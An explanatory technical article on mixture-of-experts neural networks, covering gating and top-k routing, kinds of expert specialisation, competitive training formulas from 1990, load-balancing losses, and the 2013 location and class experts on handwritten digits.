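# Do Gated Modular Networks Develop Interpretable Experts? Location, Class and Other Divisions of Labour

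## Experts, gates and what it means to specialise

A mixture of experts is a neural network, or a single layer of one, that contains several parallel subnetworks called experts. A small learned component, called the gate or, in many papers, the router, weights the experts separately for each input. The experts in a layer usually share one architecture and differ only in their parameters. Despite the name, nothing in the design guarantees that each expert will specialise in a subject such as medicine or arithmetic. Nobody assigns them subjects. Any division of labour develops during training, and researchers have to find out afterwards what it is.

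Specialisation is sometimes easy to see. In *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013) trained a small two-layer mixture on images of handwritten digits. The first layer divided the images by where the digit was, and the second by which digit it was. An expert is location-based if its use depends on where an object is, regardless of what it is, and class-based if its use depends on what the object is, regardless of where it is. Today's largest mixtures have over a million times as many parameters as that network, and researchers disagree about whether the experts in these models have roles that anyone could describe.

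### The weighted sum

Suppose a layer has N experts. Write x for the input, Eᵢ(x) for what expert i computes from it, and gᵢ(x) for the weight that the gate gives expert i. The layer's output is

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

The network runs the experts, multiplies each output by its weight, and adds up the results. The outputs are vectors (lists of numbers) of equal length, so they can be added. In most designs, the gate multiplies x by a table of learned numbers to get one score per expert, then applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The resulting weights are all positive and sum to one.

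This approach dates from around 1990. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, presented a procedure for training a system of separate networks, each of which learns to handle a subset of the training cases. Jacobs and Jordan described the same design, with its softmax gate, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*. These early systems and the 2013 network are soft mixtures, meaning that every expert contributes to every output, if only slightly. The drawback is that the whole network has to run for every input, so each added expert adds computation.

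Top-k routing avoids this. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) kept only the k highest gate scores for each input and set every other weight to exactly zero. An expert with zero weight adds nothing to the sum, so the computer can skip it. Their layers held up to thousands of experts and ran a handful of them per input. The soft mixture is the special case in which k equals N, as *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) points out.

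To see the difference, suppose a layer has four experts, the gate's scores for some input are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2.

| Expert | Gate score | Weight in a soft mixture | Weight if top-2 comes before softmax | Weight if softmax comes before top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

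The last two columns differ because designers disagree about the order of the two steps. Shazeer and colleagues discarded the low scores first, so the surviving weights sum to one. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes the reverse order, in which the surviving experts keep the weights they had in the full list. Both orders are in use, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts* (Mu and Lin, 2025). They select the same experts but give them different weights, which matters when comparing gate weights between models.

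If the four experts return the single numbers 1, 4, −2 and 10, the soft mixture gives 1.74, and top-2 routing, with weights that sum to one, gives 1.81. Expert 1 has by far the larger weight of the two selected experts, but it contributes only 0.73 of that total, while expert 2 contributes 1.08. The gate weight multiplies an expert's output, so the expert's contribution depends just as much on the size of that output. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) makes this point about language models, where an expert can be selected and still produce an output close to zero. The paper therefore measures an expert's activity by its gate weight times the length of its output vector.

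Herbst and colleagues call mixtures of experts the dominant choice for scaling up language models, and recent releases support this. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token (a word or part of a word). The model in *Kimi K3* (2026) has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, and its gates pick 16 of 896 experts per token. Both models use less than 4% of their parameters at a time. Not long ago, experts were fewer and larger. Mixtral, an influential open model, had eight per layer and used two, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a few large experts tend to relearn the same common abilities.

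In the first several layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed hash function, a kind of arbitrary lookup rule, replaces the learned gate and assigns each token to experts according to the token's identity number alone. DeepSeek also uses the word "expert" for whole models that it trains separately on mathematics, coding and so on before merging their abilities into one model. Unlike the experts inside a layer, these models have specialities that DeepSeek assigned.

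### What reaches an expert

In the 2013 network, the gate weighted the experts once for a whole image. Many later image models cut the image into small square patches, and the gate sends each patch to experts separately. In language models, the gate works on tokens. Shazeer and colleagues applied it at each position in the text, so neighbouring words could go to different experts.

Changing the unit changes what "location" means. When a gate handles whole images, a location-based expert is one that the gate favours when the object is in a particular part of the image, such as the upper left, so the network must in some way register where the object is. When a gate handles patches, location can mean the patch's own position in the grid. An expert that receives every patch from the top row is also location-based, but the network only has to keep track of each patch's position, and the top row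 may show nothing but sky. In text, location is a position in a sequence, such as the first token or the five-hundredth. The meaning of class changes too. A whole image of a dog has an obvious class, but a patch of brown fur belongs to the class "dog" only because of the patches around it. A finding about location or class in one kind of model may therefore not apply to another, even when the same term is used for both.

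A gate can also divide inputs only by differences that are present in what it receives. Jacobs and Jordan gave a mixture of experts two tasks, identifying which of nine objects appeared on an artificial retina and reporting which of nine places it occupied. The experts received the image, but the gate received only a label for the current task. It could therefore separate the "what" task from the "where" task, but it could not send objects on the left to one expert and objects on the right to another.

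In a deep network, the gate usually receives a hidden state, the vector that represents a patch or token at a given layer. Most large language models are transformers, which alternate between attention, which moves information between positions, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position by itself. Mu and Lin explain that the mixture of experts usually replaces a feed-forward block. Each block adds its output to the hidden state and passes the sum on. By the tenth layer, the vector for the word "bank" may therefore carry traces of "river" or "loan" from earlier in the sentence, along with information about position and grammar. A record that "bank" went to expert 12 doesn't show which of these the gate was responding to.

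During training, a gate left alone tends to collapse, sending almost all inputs to a few experts and leaving the rest untrained, because the experts it favours early get more practice. Load balancing is any constraint or added penalty that prevents this by spreading the inputs out. It also limits how experts can specialise. If the 896 experts in a Kimi K3 layer were used equally, each would process about 1.8% of tokens, so no single expert could process all the text on a subject that made up a tenth of the total. Some of what an expert receives may reflect load balancing more than any affinity between the expert and the material.

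### Units with more than one meaning

Many units in neural networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so no single description fits them. This makes it hard to interpret a network part by part, and the problem is older than the current models. Researchers first applied the term to neurons, the individual numbers inside a layer, but it also applies to experts. Lasy and colleagues report an expert in a language model that the gate selects for both medical conditions and electronic components.

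The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by letting features share units. A space of 100 dimensions has room for only 100 perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can give each feature one of these directions and tolerate some interference. The interference does little harm as long as features that overlap rarely occur together, which is plausible for medical conditions and electronic components. Each neuron then helps represent many features. Lasy and colleagues argue that something similar happens at the level of experts, with unrelated subjects sharing an expert for the same reason.

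### Three claims in one word

Writers on these models can mean quite different things when they say that experts "specialise". Lasy and colleagues summarise the common view as saying that experts specialise in parts of the data "or different types of computation". Mu and Lin move from one meaning to the other within a few lines, saying that the gate should send similar data to the same expert, which then develops expertise in a domain. That may well happen, but it is a prediction about training, and the routing and the expertise need separate evidence.

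Experts have routing specialisation when the gate sends them different inputs. This is the easiest kind of specialisation to establish, since it takes only a record of the gate's choices, but it can mean very little. The hash layers of DeepSeek-V4 have it by construction, because an arbitrary rule always sends a given token to the same experts.

Experts are functionally specialised when they compute different things from an input. The clean test is to give two experts the same input and compare their outputs. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives a minimal example. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the gate sends those up to one half to expert 1 and the rest to expert 2. Each expert makes a small error ε on its own half and an error δ on the other. If δ is much larger than ε, the experts are specialised, and good routing keeps the error at ε everywhere.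 If δ is about equal to ε, either expert would do equally well on both halves, however sharply the gate splits the inputs. In the extreme case, the experts are identical. The weighted sum of their outputs is then (g₁ + g₂)E₁(x), which equals E₁(x) for any gate weights that sum to one, so the gate's sorting has no effect on the output.

An expert can also have a narrow function while receiving varied inputs. Herbst and colleagues describe experts that may take in tokens from any subject but consistently promote a narrow set of next tokens, such as the brackets that close an expression in the typesetting language LaTeX. A tally of subjects would make such an expert look like a generalist. Their score for functional specialisation compares the tokens that different experts promote, each on the inputs it receives. This is informative but less strict than the same-input test, because two identical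 experts would also promote different tokens if the gate sent them different text.

The remaining claim is that the model depends on the division, so that its performance drops if someone removes an expert or sends its inputs elsewhere. Neither of the other claims implies this. Two experts may compute different things that have the same effect on later layers, an expert's contribution may be too small to matter, or other experts may compensate for its removal. Only an intervention can settle the question, and its result still needs careful interpretation. Lasy and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model kept most of its quality at writing code after researchers removed half its experts. The model evidently did not need the removed experts much for code, but the remaining experts may do other things too.

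It also matters which parts the intervention removes. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* that models rely on particular neurons for particular domains, such as mathematics or medicine, and that these neurons are spread over experts that serve several domains. A model can thus depend on specialised parts that do not correspond to its individual experts.

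### Whether the division has a name

A division of labour could be real in all three senses and still be hard to describe. "Digits near the top left" is a role that a person can state, check against new images and use to predict what the gate will do. The hash rule in DeepSeek-V4 is perfectly predictable, but the only full description of an expert's share is a list of tokens. A learned gate could divide inputs just as consistently and in a way that is just as hard to put into words, or it could give an expert five unrelated roles, each clear by itself. Whether the second case counts as interpretable depends partly on what the description is for. A list of the five roles is enough to predict when the gate will select the expert, but it is less useful to someone who wants to delete one ability and leave the other four alone.

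Interpretable experts might let people inspect a large model in parts. OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model used throughout this research, has 16 layers of 64 experts, or 1,024 in all. If each expert had an accurate one-sentence description, a person could read the whole list in an afternoon, and an engineer tracing a fault could go straight to the few experts involved. Herbst and colleagues expect auditing and debugging to become easier if readable roles prove general, but add that the same descriptions would help someone trying to bypass a model's safety behaviour. They also warn that a short label can hide how an expert behaves on other prompts or in combination with other experts, and they recommend testing labels before using them, by removing experts and trying unfamiliar inputs.

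## How a gate and its experts come to divide the work

When training begins, the experts in a layer differ only in their random initial parameters, and the gate usually gives them equal weight. Their roles develop through a feedback loop. The gate gives more weight to the expert that does better on an input, and the expert with more weight receives more of the correction for inputs of that kind. The papers that introduced mixtures of experts in 1990 and 1991 express this loop in a few formulas simple enough to work through by hand.

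### Competition over a single case

The obvious way to train a mixture is to compare its blended output with the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is 10, and two experts with equal gate weight return 11 and 8. The blend is 9.5, so training pushes both outputs up. This moves expert 1 further from 10 to compensate for expert 2's error. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that this method makes experts cooperate and tends to leave many of them active on every case. They replaced it with an error function that requires each expert to produce the whole answer by itself.

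Jacobs and Jordan explain the replacement in terms of probability. Treat the gate's weights as probabilities, and suppose that each answer arose in two stages: a random draw picked expert i with probability gᵢ, and then Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with variance σ² shifted that expert's output Eᵢ. Leaving out a constant, the likelihood of the correct answer y* is

L = Σᵢ gᵢ exp(−‖y* − Eᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

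where ‖y* − Eᵢ‖² is the squared error of expert i. Training adjusts the gate and the experts together to make ln L as large as possible. The original formula allows each expert its own variance, but a shared one is enough to show how the competition works.

Given the correct answer, Bayes' rule yields the probability that expert i was its source:

hᵢ = gᵢ exp(−‖y* − Eᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ gⱼ exp(−‖y* − Eⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

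Here hᵢ is the expert's posterior weight, or its share of the credit for the case. The gate sets gᵢ before the answer is known, and hᵢ is the revised weight once it is known.

The gate computes its weights from scores sᵢ through the softmax. Write ℓᵢ for the exponential term of expert i. Substituting the softmax into ln L gives

ln L = ln Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) ℓⱼ − ln Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The derivative of the first term with respect to sᵢ is hᵢ, and the derivative of the second is gᵢ, so

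∂ ln L / ∂sᵢ = hᵢ − gᵢ

The gate therefore raises an expert's score when the expert earned more credit than the gate had predicted, and lowers it when the expert earned less. Differentiating with respect to the expert's output gives the other half of the loop:

∂ ln L / ∂Eᵢ = hᵢ (y* − Eᵢ) / σ²

Each expert moves towards the correct answer, in proportion to its share of the credit.

In the example, the squared errors are 1 and 4. With a variance of 1, the exponential terms are about 0.61 and 0.14, and since the gate weights are equal, the posteriors are about 0.82 and 0.18. The gate's gradient is +0.32 for expert 1 and −0.32 for expert 2. Expert 1's output moves down towards 10 with a strength of 0.82 × 1 = 0.82, and expert 2's output moves up towards 10 with a strength of 0.18 × 2 ≈ 0.36. The better expert gets more than twice the correction, although its error is half as large.

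Jacobs and colleagues also tried a simpler competitive rule, in which the gate weight alone scales each expert's correction. With equal gate weights, the worse expert in the example would receive twice the correction of the better one. The simpler rule worked in practice, but the rule with posteriors performed better. They attribute the difference to early training, when the gate does not yet distinguish between the experts.

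The variance affects how sharply the credit splits. With σ² = 0.25, the same two errors give posteriors of about 0.998 and 0.002. In some of these experiments the researchers set σ by hand, so they partly chose how sharp the resulting division would be.

### From a small lead to a role, or to collapse

Suppose the network trains repeatedly on the same case, the experts' errors stay fixed, and each update moves the gate's scores by the full gradient. The gate weight of expert 1 rises from 0.50 to 0.65, 0.75 and then 0.81, and its posterior rises from 0.82 to 0.95. In real training the errors change too. Expert 1 gets most of the correction on this case, so it improves on it and its posterior rises further.

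Whether this produces a division of labour depends on how the experts' relative errors vary across inputs. If expert 1 has squared errors of 1 on inputs of kind A and 4 on inputs of kind B, and expert 2 has the reverse, the posteriors are 0.82 and 0.18 on A and 0.18 and 0.82 on B. A gate that can distinguish A from B will learn to send them to different experts, and each expert will then improve mostly on its own kind. But if expert 1 starts with an error of 1 on both kinds, and expert 2 with an error of 4 on both, expert 1's posterior is 0.82 on every input. The same formulas that produced specialisation then produce collapse, in which the gate shifts towards expert 1 on every input and expert 2 receives less and less of the correction that might have made it useful.

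The early experiments show both outcomes in one network. Jacobs and colleagues trained mixtures of experts to distinguish four vowels by their first and second formants (the main resonant frequencies of the voice). The vowels formed two overlapping pairs, and each expert could draw only one straight boundary. At first, all the experts' boundaries moved toward the best single line for all four vowels. Then some experts began to receive more error from one pair than from the other, and the boundaries diverged. In one run with eight experts, one handled the first pair, and two others handled the second, approximating its slightly curved boundary with two straight pieces. The other five had gate weights of practically zero by the end. In every run with four or eight experts, only two or three stayed in use.

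On this task, the division of labour roughly halved the number of passes through the data needed for learning, but it did not improve accuracy. The mixtures and ordinary networks of similar size both classified 90% of the test vowels correctly. It is also hard to call the unused experts a failure, since two or three lines were enough to separate the vowels. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, even credit such pruning with part of their mixtures' good performance on new speakers. Idle experts are a much bigger waste in a large modern network, where the experts hold most of the parameters.

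Today's language models train on the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs instead of using the 1990 error function. This is the cooperative scoring that Jacobs and colleagues had moved away from. Much of the competition now comes from top-k routing, because an expert outside the top k gets no correction, whereas an expert in a soft mixture gets at least a little on every input. The early formulas therefore describe the first mixtures precisely but are only a guide to current ones, though both have the loop between use and improvement.

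### The "what" and "where" tasks

Jacobs and Jordan gave their mixture two tasks, identifying an object ("what") and reporting its place ("where"). Both come from *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?* (Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn, 1989), which used small neural networks to study why the primate brain identifies objects and processes their positions along different pathways. Bullinaria's *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems* describes the images as nine patterns of 3 × 3 cells, each shown at nine positions in a 5 × 5 grid, which makes 81 images.

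The mixture had three experts. One had 36 hidden units (intermediate neurons between input and output), another had 18, and the last had none, so it could only compute weighted sums of its inputs. With these images, the "where" task is linearly separable, meaning that one weighted sum per place is enough to pick out the right place, but the "what" task needs hidden units.

In the simulations, the expert without hidden units always learned "where", and one of the others learned "what". Competition thus matched each task to a network of suitable structure, although a single large expert could have learned both tasks, or the two experts with hidden units could have learned one each. Jacobs and Jordan do not trace how the simplest expert came out ahead on "where". It had the fewest parameters to adjust on a task that it could solve, so it may well have gained an early lead that the feedback loop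 then enlarged.

The gate received only the task label, so it could learn just two sets of weights, one per task. It did not have to learn to separate what an image shows from where the object appears, because the researchers supplied that distinction. Training determined only which expert handled which task.

Even the advantage of keeping the two tasks apart may depend on the training method. Bullinaria simulated networks that evolved over many generations, selected for faster learning. His earlier simulations had favoured separate groups of hidden units for "what" and "where" when the networks trained on squared error, the measure that Rueckl and colleagues used. When the error measure could evolve too, the networks evolved to use cross-entropy, now the standard choice for classification, and shared all their hidden units between the tasks. His explanation is that squared error, with the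 usual output units, produces very small corrections when an answer is badly wrong, so damage that one task does to the other is hard to undo. Bullinaria also notes that it is difficult to set up a gated mixture without a bias towards separate modules.

In other early experiments, the gate had to learn more. In the same paper, Jacobs and Jordan trained six experts to control a simulated robot arm carrying various loads. The gate received each load's identity but not its mass, yet the experts came to specialise in light, medium or heavy loads because loads of similar mass require similar control.

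Nowlan and Hinton found something similar with ten vowels from 75 speakers, and their experiments also show that the division depends heavily on the gate's input. When the gate received the formants, the mixture divided the vowels by tongue position, and the four front vowels always went to one expert. When the gate received the speaker's identity instead, it grouped speakers roughly into men, women and children, although its input did not indicate which group a speaker belonged to. In a typical run, one expert handled 84% of the men and another 87% of the children, while the women were spread over several experts, none of which handled more than 43% of them. The recordings and the task were the same in both cases, so the second mixture's grouping is not evidence that vowel recognition divides naturally by type of speaker.

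### When a division is certain to emerge

These experiments show that experts can diversify, but not why. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* that experts come to divide the work under particular conditions. The two most important are clustered data and nonlinear experts.

Each input in their proof is a set of patches to be classified as plus or minus. One patch carries a signal whose sign gives the answer, and every cluster of inputs has its own signal. A decoy patch carries another cluster's signal with a random sign. A third patch identifies the cluster, and the rest are noise. A network needs the identifying patch to tell the signal from the decoy. A network that processes every patch separately and adds up the results cannot do this, no matter how large it is. If signals and decoys are equally strong, it misclassifies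 at least one input in eight.

A mixture can solve the problem because its gate can use the identifying patch to route each input, so each expert only has to detect the signal of one cluster and ignore the others. According to the theorem, gradient descent (small repeated steps that reduce the error) from ordinary random starting values will find this solution with high probability, provided there are enough data and somewhat more experts than clusters. The experts end up in one group per cluster, and the gate sends nearly every input to the right group.

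The proof follows training through two stages. At first the gate's scores are close to zero, and the added noise makes it choose almost at random, so every expert receives inputs from all clusters. By chance, each expert's starting parameters align slightly better with one cluster's signal than with the others. The experts in the proof cube the match between a filter and a patch. Since the derivative of z³ is 3z², a filter that matches one signal twice as well as another initially learns it four times as fast. Small accidental preferences therefore grow into real differences in ability before the gate has learned anything. In the second stage, the gate learns to detect the patches that identify each cluster and begins to route by cluster. With linear experts the derivative is constant, so a slight initial preference is not amplified in this way.

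Chen and colleagues checked this with eight experts on artificial data containing four clusters. They used dispatch entropy to measure how the gate sorted the inputs. It is zero if each expert receives inputs from only one cluster and about 1.39 if every expert receives all four equally. The single networks had as many filters as all eight experts together.

| Model | Test accuracy | Dispatch entropy |
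|---|---|---|
| Single linear network | 74.8% | – |
| Single nonlinear network | 72.7% | – |
| Mixture of linear experts | 95.9% | 1.160 |
| Mixture of nonlinear experts | 99.99% | 0.008 |

The nonlinear mixture recovered the clusters almost perfectly. The linear mixture barely sorted by cluster, yet it beat a single network by more than 20 points, so a mixture's good performance is not evidence that its experts have divided the data into its obvious groups. In one nonlinear run with perfect accuracy, each of the eight experts started with about 2,000 inputs. By the end, four experts had one cluster each and the other four had no inputs.

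On photographs, the benefit depended on the task. Mixtures were no better than single networks at classifying CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The researchers then added copies rotated by 30 degrees and changed the task to detecting whether an image had been rotated. On this task, a mixture built on ResNet18, a widely used image network, scored 92.6%, against 88.2% for the single version. They suggest that some of the object classes act as clusters here, since the cues for rotation differ between, say, a ship and a horse. The clusters a gate finds therefore need not be the categories the network has to report. In the theorem, too, the gate's division is unrelated to the answer, because both answers are equally common in every cluster.

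The theorem covers a simplified setting in which all the signals are perpendicular to one another. The proof also rescales every expert's updates to the same length, so an expert that receives few inputs learns as fast as one that receives many. This removes the feedback that causes collapse, a large part of the difficulty in practice. The evidence against linear experts comes from the experiments.

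*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from classification to predicting continuous quantities. Part of what the networks have to learn is common to all clusters but enters with weights that sum to zero, so the corrections a single network receives from different clusters tend to cancel. A mixture can separate the clusters and learn each one's version. Again, the experts first begin to specialise in particular clusters, and the gate then learns to route inputs accordingly. However, this order is partly built into the procedure, which trains the experts and the gate in separate phases. The result supports the idea that a gate can learn from weak initial specialisation, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when everything trains at once.

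### Preventing collapse without erasing the division

Engineers usually cannot fix collapse by rescaling, so they add load balancing. Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever kept a running total of each expert's use and temporarily blocked any expert whose total got too far ahead of the others. Shazeer and colleagues instead added to the training loss a penalty that grew as the experts' loads became more uneven. They also initialized their networks with roughly equal loads, because the penalty takes time to have an effect.

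The version now common in language models multiplies two quantities for each expert and adds up the results:

balancing loss = N Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

The load-balancing loss is N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens for which the gate selects expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the gate gives that expert. With four experts and one selected per token, an even spread gives a loss of 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If the gate sends every token to one expert with full probability, the loss is 4. Because fᵢ does not change smoothly, the training signal passes through Pᵢ and pushes each expert's probability down in proportion to fᵢ.

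The formula doesn't specify which tokens to count, and the choice can change the loss a great deal. Large models train on many processors, each handling a micro-batch of perhaps a few sequences of text. Suppose one micro-batch contains only code and another only prose, and the gate divides the code evenly between experts 1 and 2 and the prose evenly between experts 3 and 4. Across both micro-batches, each expert gets a quarter of the tokens, and the loss is at its minimum of 1. Within each micro-batch, two experts get half the tokens each and two get none, so the loss is 4 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 2. If the training software computes the loss separately for each micro-batch, it penalises the kind of specialisation that people hoped to see.

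Many widely used training programs computed it this way. In *Demons in the Detail* (2025), Qiu, Huang and colleagues compared this with balancing over a global batch, meaning all the sequences that contribute to one update of the model. Their method only requires the processors to share their counts of expert use. Where there were too few processors to cover the whole batch, a buffer accumulated the counts over several rounds. They trained language models of three sizes, with 64 experts per layer in the smallest and 160 in the others. The gate selected four experts for each token, in addition to four that processed every token.

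| Model size and training data | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 4 | 7.347 | 48.97 | 21.30 |
| | 512 | 7.198 | 49.84 | 25.40 |
| 15 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 16 | 5.778 | 59.99 | 48.07 |
| | 512 | 5.603 | 60.78 | 54.28 |
| 43 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | 8 | 5.862 | 54.98 | 42.08 |
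| | 128, with buffer | 5.779 | 57.30 | 46.32 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. Broader balancing improved all three measures at every model size. The fall in perplexity is better evidence than the GSM8K scores, which are erratic: the smallest model scored 28.81 when balanced over 128 sequences, higher than with 512. Another balancing method, which adjusts the gate's scores directly instead of adding a loss, also worked much better over the global batch.

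Balancing over a global batch could help because its tokens are more varied or because a larger count gives a less noisy estimate of expert use. To test which mattered, Qiu and colleagues balanced over a random sample of the global batch no larger than a micro-batch. In the smaller run, this gave a perplexity of 8.041, almost the same as the 8.038 of full global balancing and well below the 8.167 of ordinary micro-batches. The gain evidently came from the variety of the tokens rather than their number. Weakening the micro-batch penalty helped very little, lowering perplexity only to 8.154 at the best weight they tried.

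With micro-batch balancing, the gate used experts about equally whatever the subject, and selected none for more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics. With global balancing, it selected many experts for over 20% of mathematics tokens each. Three collections of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, and these barely overlapped with the experts most used for code. General English text had fewer heavily used experts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for the loss of specialisation under small batches, based on a proof that balancing makes the gate ignore what the inputs have in common.

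The timing of broad balancing also mattered. The researchers trained the smallest model for 100,000 steps and switched some runs partway through from balancing over 2 sequences to balancing over 512. The final perplexity was 7.199 for balancing over 512 from the start, 7.283 for switching at step 10,000, 7.322 for switching at step 50,000, and 7.383 for balancing over 2 throughout. Narrow balancing during only the first tenth of training therefore removed nearly half of the possible gain, probably because the gate's choices settle early. This fits the proofs, in which small early differences decide which expert goes with which cluster.

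The experiment shows that a detail of the training software can determine whether experts appear to specialise by subject. It provides strong evidence about routing specialisation and the models' overall performance, but weaker evidence about what the experts compute, because the analysis relies mainly on how often the gate selects each expert, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Broader balancing also slows training, since some processors get more work than others at any given moment. The largest model trained 5.8% more slowly, but adding back a very weak micro-batch penalty reduced the slowdown to 2.6% with little loss of quality.

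### Losses that push experts apart

Relaxing the balance requirement lets experts specialise but doesn't force them to, so a growing number of researchers add a loss that rewards differences between experts. They disagree about where to apply it.

Some methods apply a similarity penalty to what the experts compute. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025) penalises the selected experts for producing similar outputs from the same token, and adds another loss that encourages the gate's scores for each expert to vary more from token to token. Comparing outputs on the same token directly targets functional specialisation. But *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that experts can satisfy one earlier loss of this kind in an unintended way, by shrinking their outputs to zero. It rescales the outputs before comparing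 them so that only their directions count.

*Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (2025) raises a more basic objection, arguing that making outputs orthogonal (perpendicular to each other) is not the same as making experts specialised, and that nobody yet knows how much specialisation is best. The objection seems right, because two experts could return perpendicular vectors for every token without either handling any subject or type of input better than the other. The paper also notes that several of these losses have been tested only in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, when much of the division of labour already exists.

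The measured benefits in that setting are often small. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with added losses that act within and across layers. The model's score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 92.07% to 95.73%, a gain of six problems out of 164. Its average on MMLU rose by 0.9 points, but its score on the humanities part of the test fell by 0.5.

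Other researchers apply the pressure to the gate. In *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) label each training text with a domain and average the gate's probabilities over all tokens in that domain. Their loss then pushes the averages for different domains apart, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and largest when they share no experts.

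They justify the loss by dividing the variety in the gate's choices into variety between domains and variety within them. In the earlier example, with four experts and equal amounts of code and prose, suppose the gate always gives its chosen expert full probability. If both domains use all four experts evenly, the total variety is ln 4, or about 1.39, and all of it is within domains. If code uses experts 1 and 2 evenly and prose uses experts 3 and 4 evenly, the total is the same, but half of it is between domains. Both arrangements satisfy load balancing over the whole batch equally well, but the divergence loss favours the one that separates the domains.

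Li and colleagues trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese and mathematics. One version of the loss used these three sources as domains, and the other used 49 finer topics. In their largest model, with 15 billion parameters and 96 experts per layer, the average score over seven tests rose from a baseline of 35.59 to 36.34 with three domains and 36.65 with 49. The 49-topic version was also ahead in the two smaller models, but with three domains the smallest model scored slightly below its baseline. These gains are modest, and about half of the largest model's improvement with 49 topics came from one test of difficult science questions.

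To test whether the experts had become less interchangeable, the researchers shuffled the gate's learned weights in one layer at a time, which sent tokens to the wrong experts. Perplexity rose whichever layer they shuffled, in every model, including those trained without the new loss, though most of the rise came from a few layers. The rise was mostly larger in the models trained to diverge, especially in one early layer of the 49-topic model. This is evidence that the models depend on which expert receives each token, but not that each expert's role matches one of the topics, since an expert may fail on unfamiliar inputs for many reasons.

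We also cannot tell from such a model which division would have emerged by itself. In 1990 the researchers gave the gate a task label as part of its input. Li and colleagues use their labels only to compute the loss, so the gate has to recognise the domain from each token's hidden state and needs no label after training. That is a harder problem for the gate, but in both cases people chose the categories in advance.

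## The 2013 experiment that found location experts and class experts

Eigen and colleagues trained the 2013 network only to name the digit in each image. The loss used the class labels but not the digits' positions, which were present only in the pixels. Any division of labour by position therefore had to be learned during training.

Eigen and colleagues, who presented the work at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2014, mainly wanted large networks that need little computation to run, rather than interpretable experts. They stacked two mixtures because this multiplies the number of possible expert combinations. Four experts in each of two layers make 16 pairs, although the network stores only eight experts. Stacking helps in this way only if the two gates divide the inputs differently. If both divided them the same way, each first-layer expert would always be paired with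 the same second-layer expert, and the network would use only four of the 16 pairs.

### Two gates in a row

Write x for the image, as a list of pixel values. The first layer blends the outputs of its four experts, and the second layer does the same with the result:

z₁ = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

z₂ = Σⱼ g′ⱼ(z₁) E′ⱼ(z₁)

output = softmax(W z₂ + b)

Here g and E are the gate weights and experts of the first layer, and g′ and E′ are those of the second. The last line turns z₂ into ten probabilities, one per digit.

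Each expert only computes weighted sums of its input and replaces negative results with zero. The gates are slightly more complicated, with a hidden layer of 20 or 50 units followed by a softmax over the four experts. This lets them separate inputs along curved boundaries, which the purely linear gates in most later designs cannot do.

The second gate receives only z₁, the blended output of the first layer. It doesn't receive the pixels or a record of which first-layer expert had the most weight, so it can respond to a digit's position only if z₁ still contains that information.

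Both layers are soft mixtures, so "the expert that handles" an image means the expert with the largest gate weight, and the 16 pairs count combinations of experts rather than separate routes through the network.

### Keeping four experts in use

Ordinary training made the network collapse. To prevent this, Eigen and colleagues added up the gate weights that each expert had received since training began. Call expert i's total after t images Gᵢ(t), and the mean total of the experts in its layer Ḡ(t). Whenever

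Gᵢ(t) − Ḡ(t) > m

for a chosen margin m, they set the expert's weight to zero for that image and rescaled the other weights to sum to one.

Suppose the margin is 9 and the gate gives expert 1 a weight of 0.7 on every image and the other three 0.1 each. The mean total rises by 0.25 per image, so expert 1's lead over the mean grows by 0.45 per image and reaches 9.45 after 21 images. The rule then blocks expert 1, and the other three get a third of the weight each. Expert 1's total stays the same while the mean rises, so after two more images its lead has fallen to 8.95 and it can take part again. If the gate still gives it a weight of 0.7, the rule soon blocks it again. Over a long run, its average share cannot stay much above a quarter.

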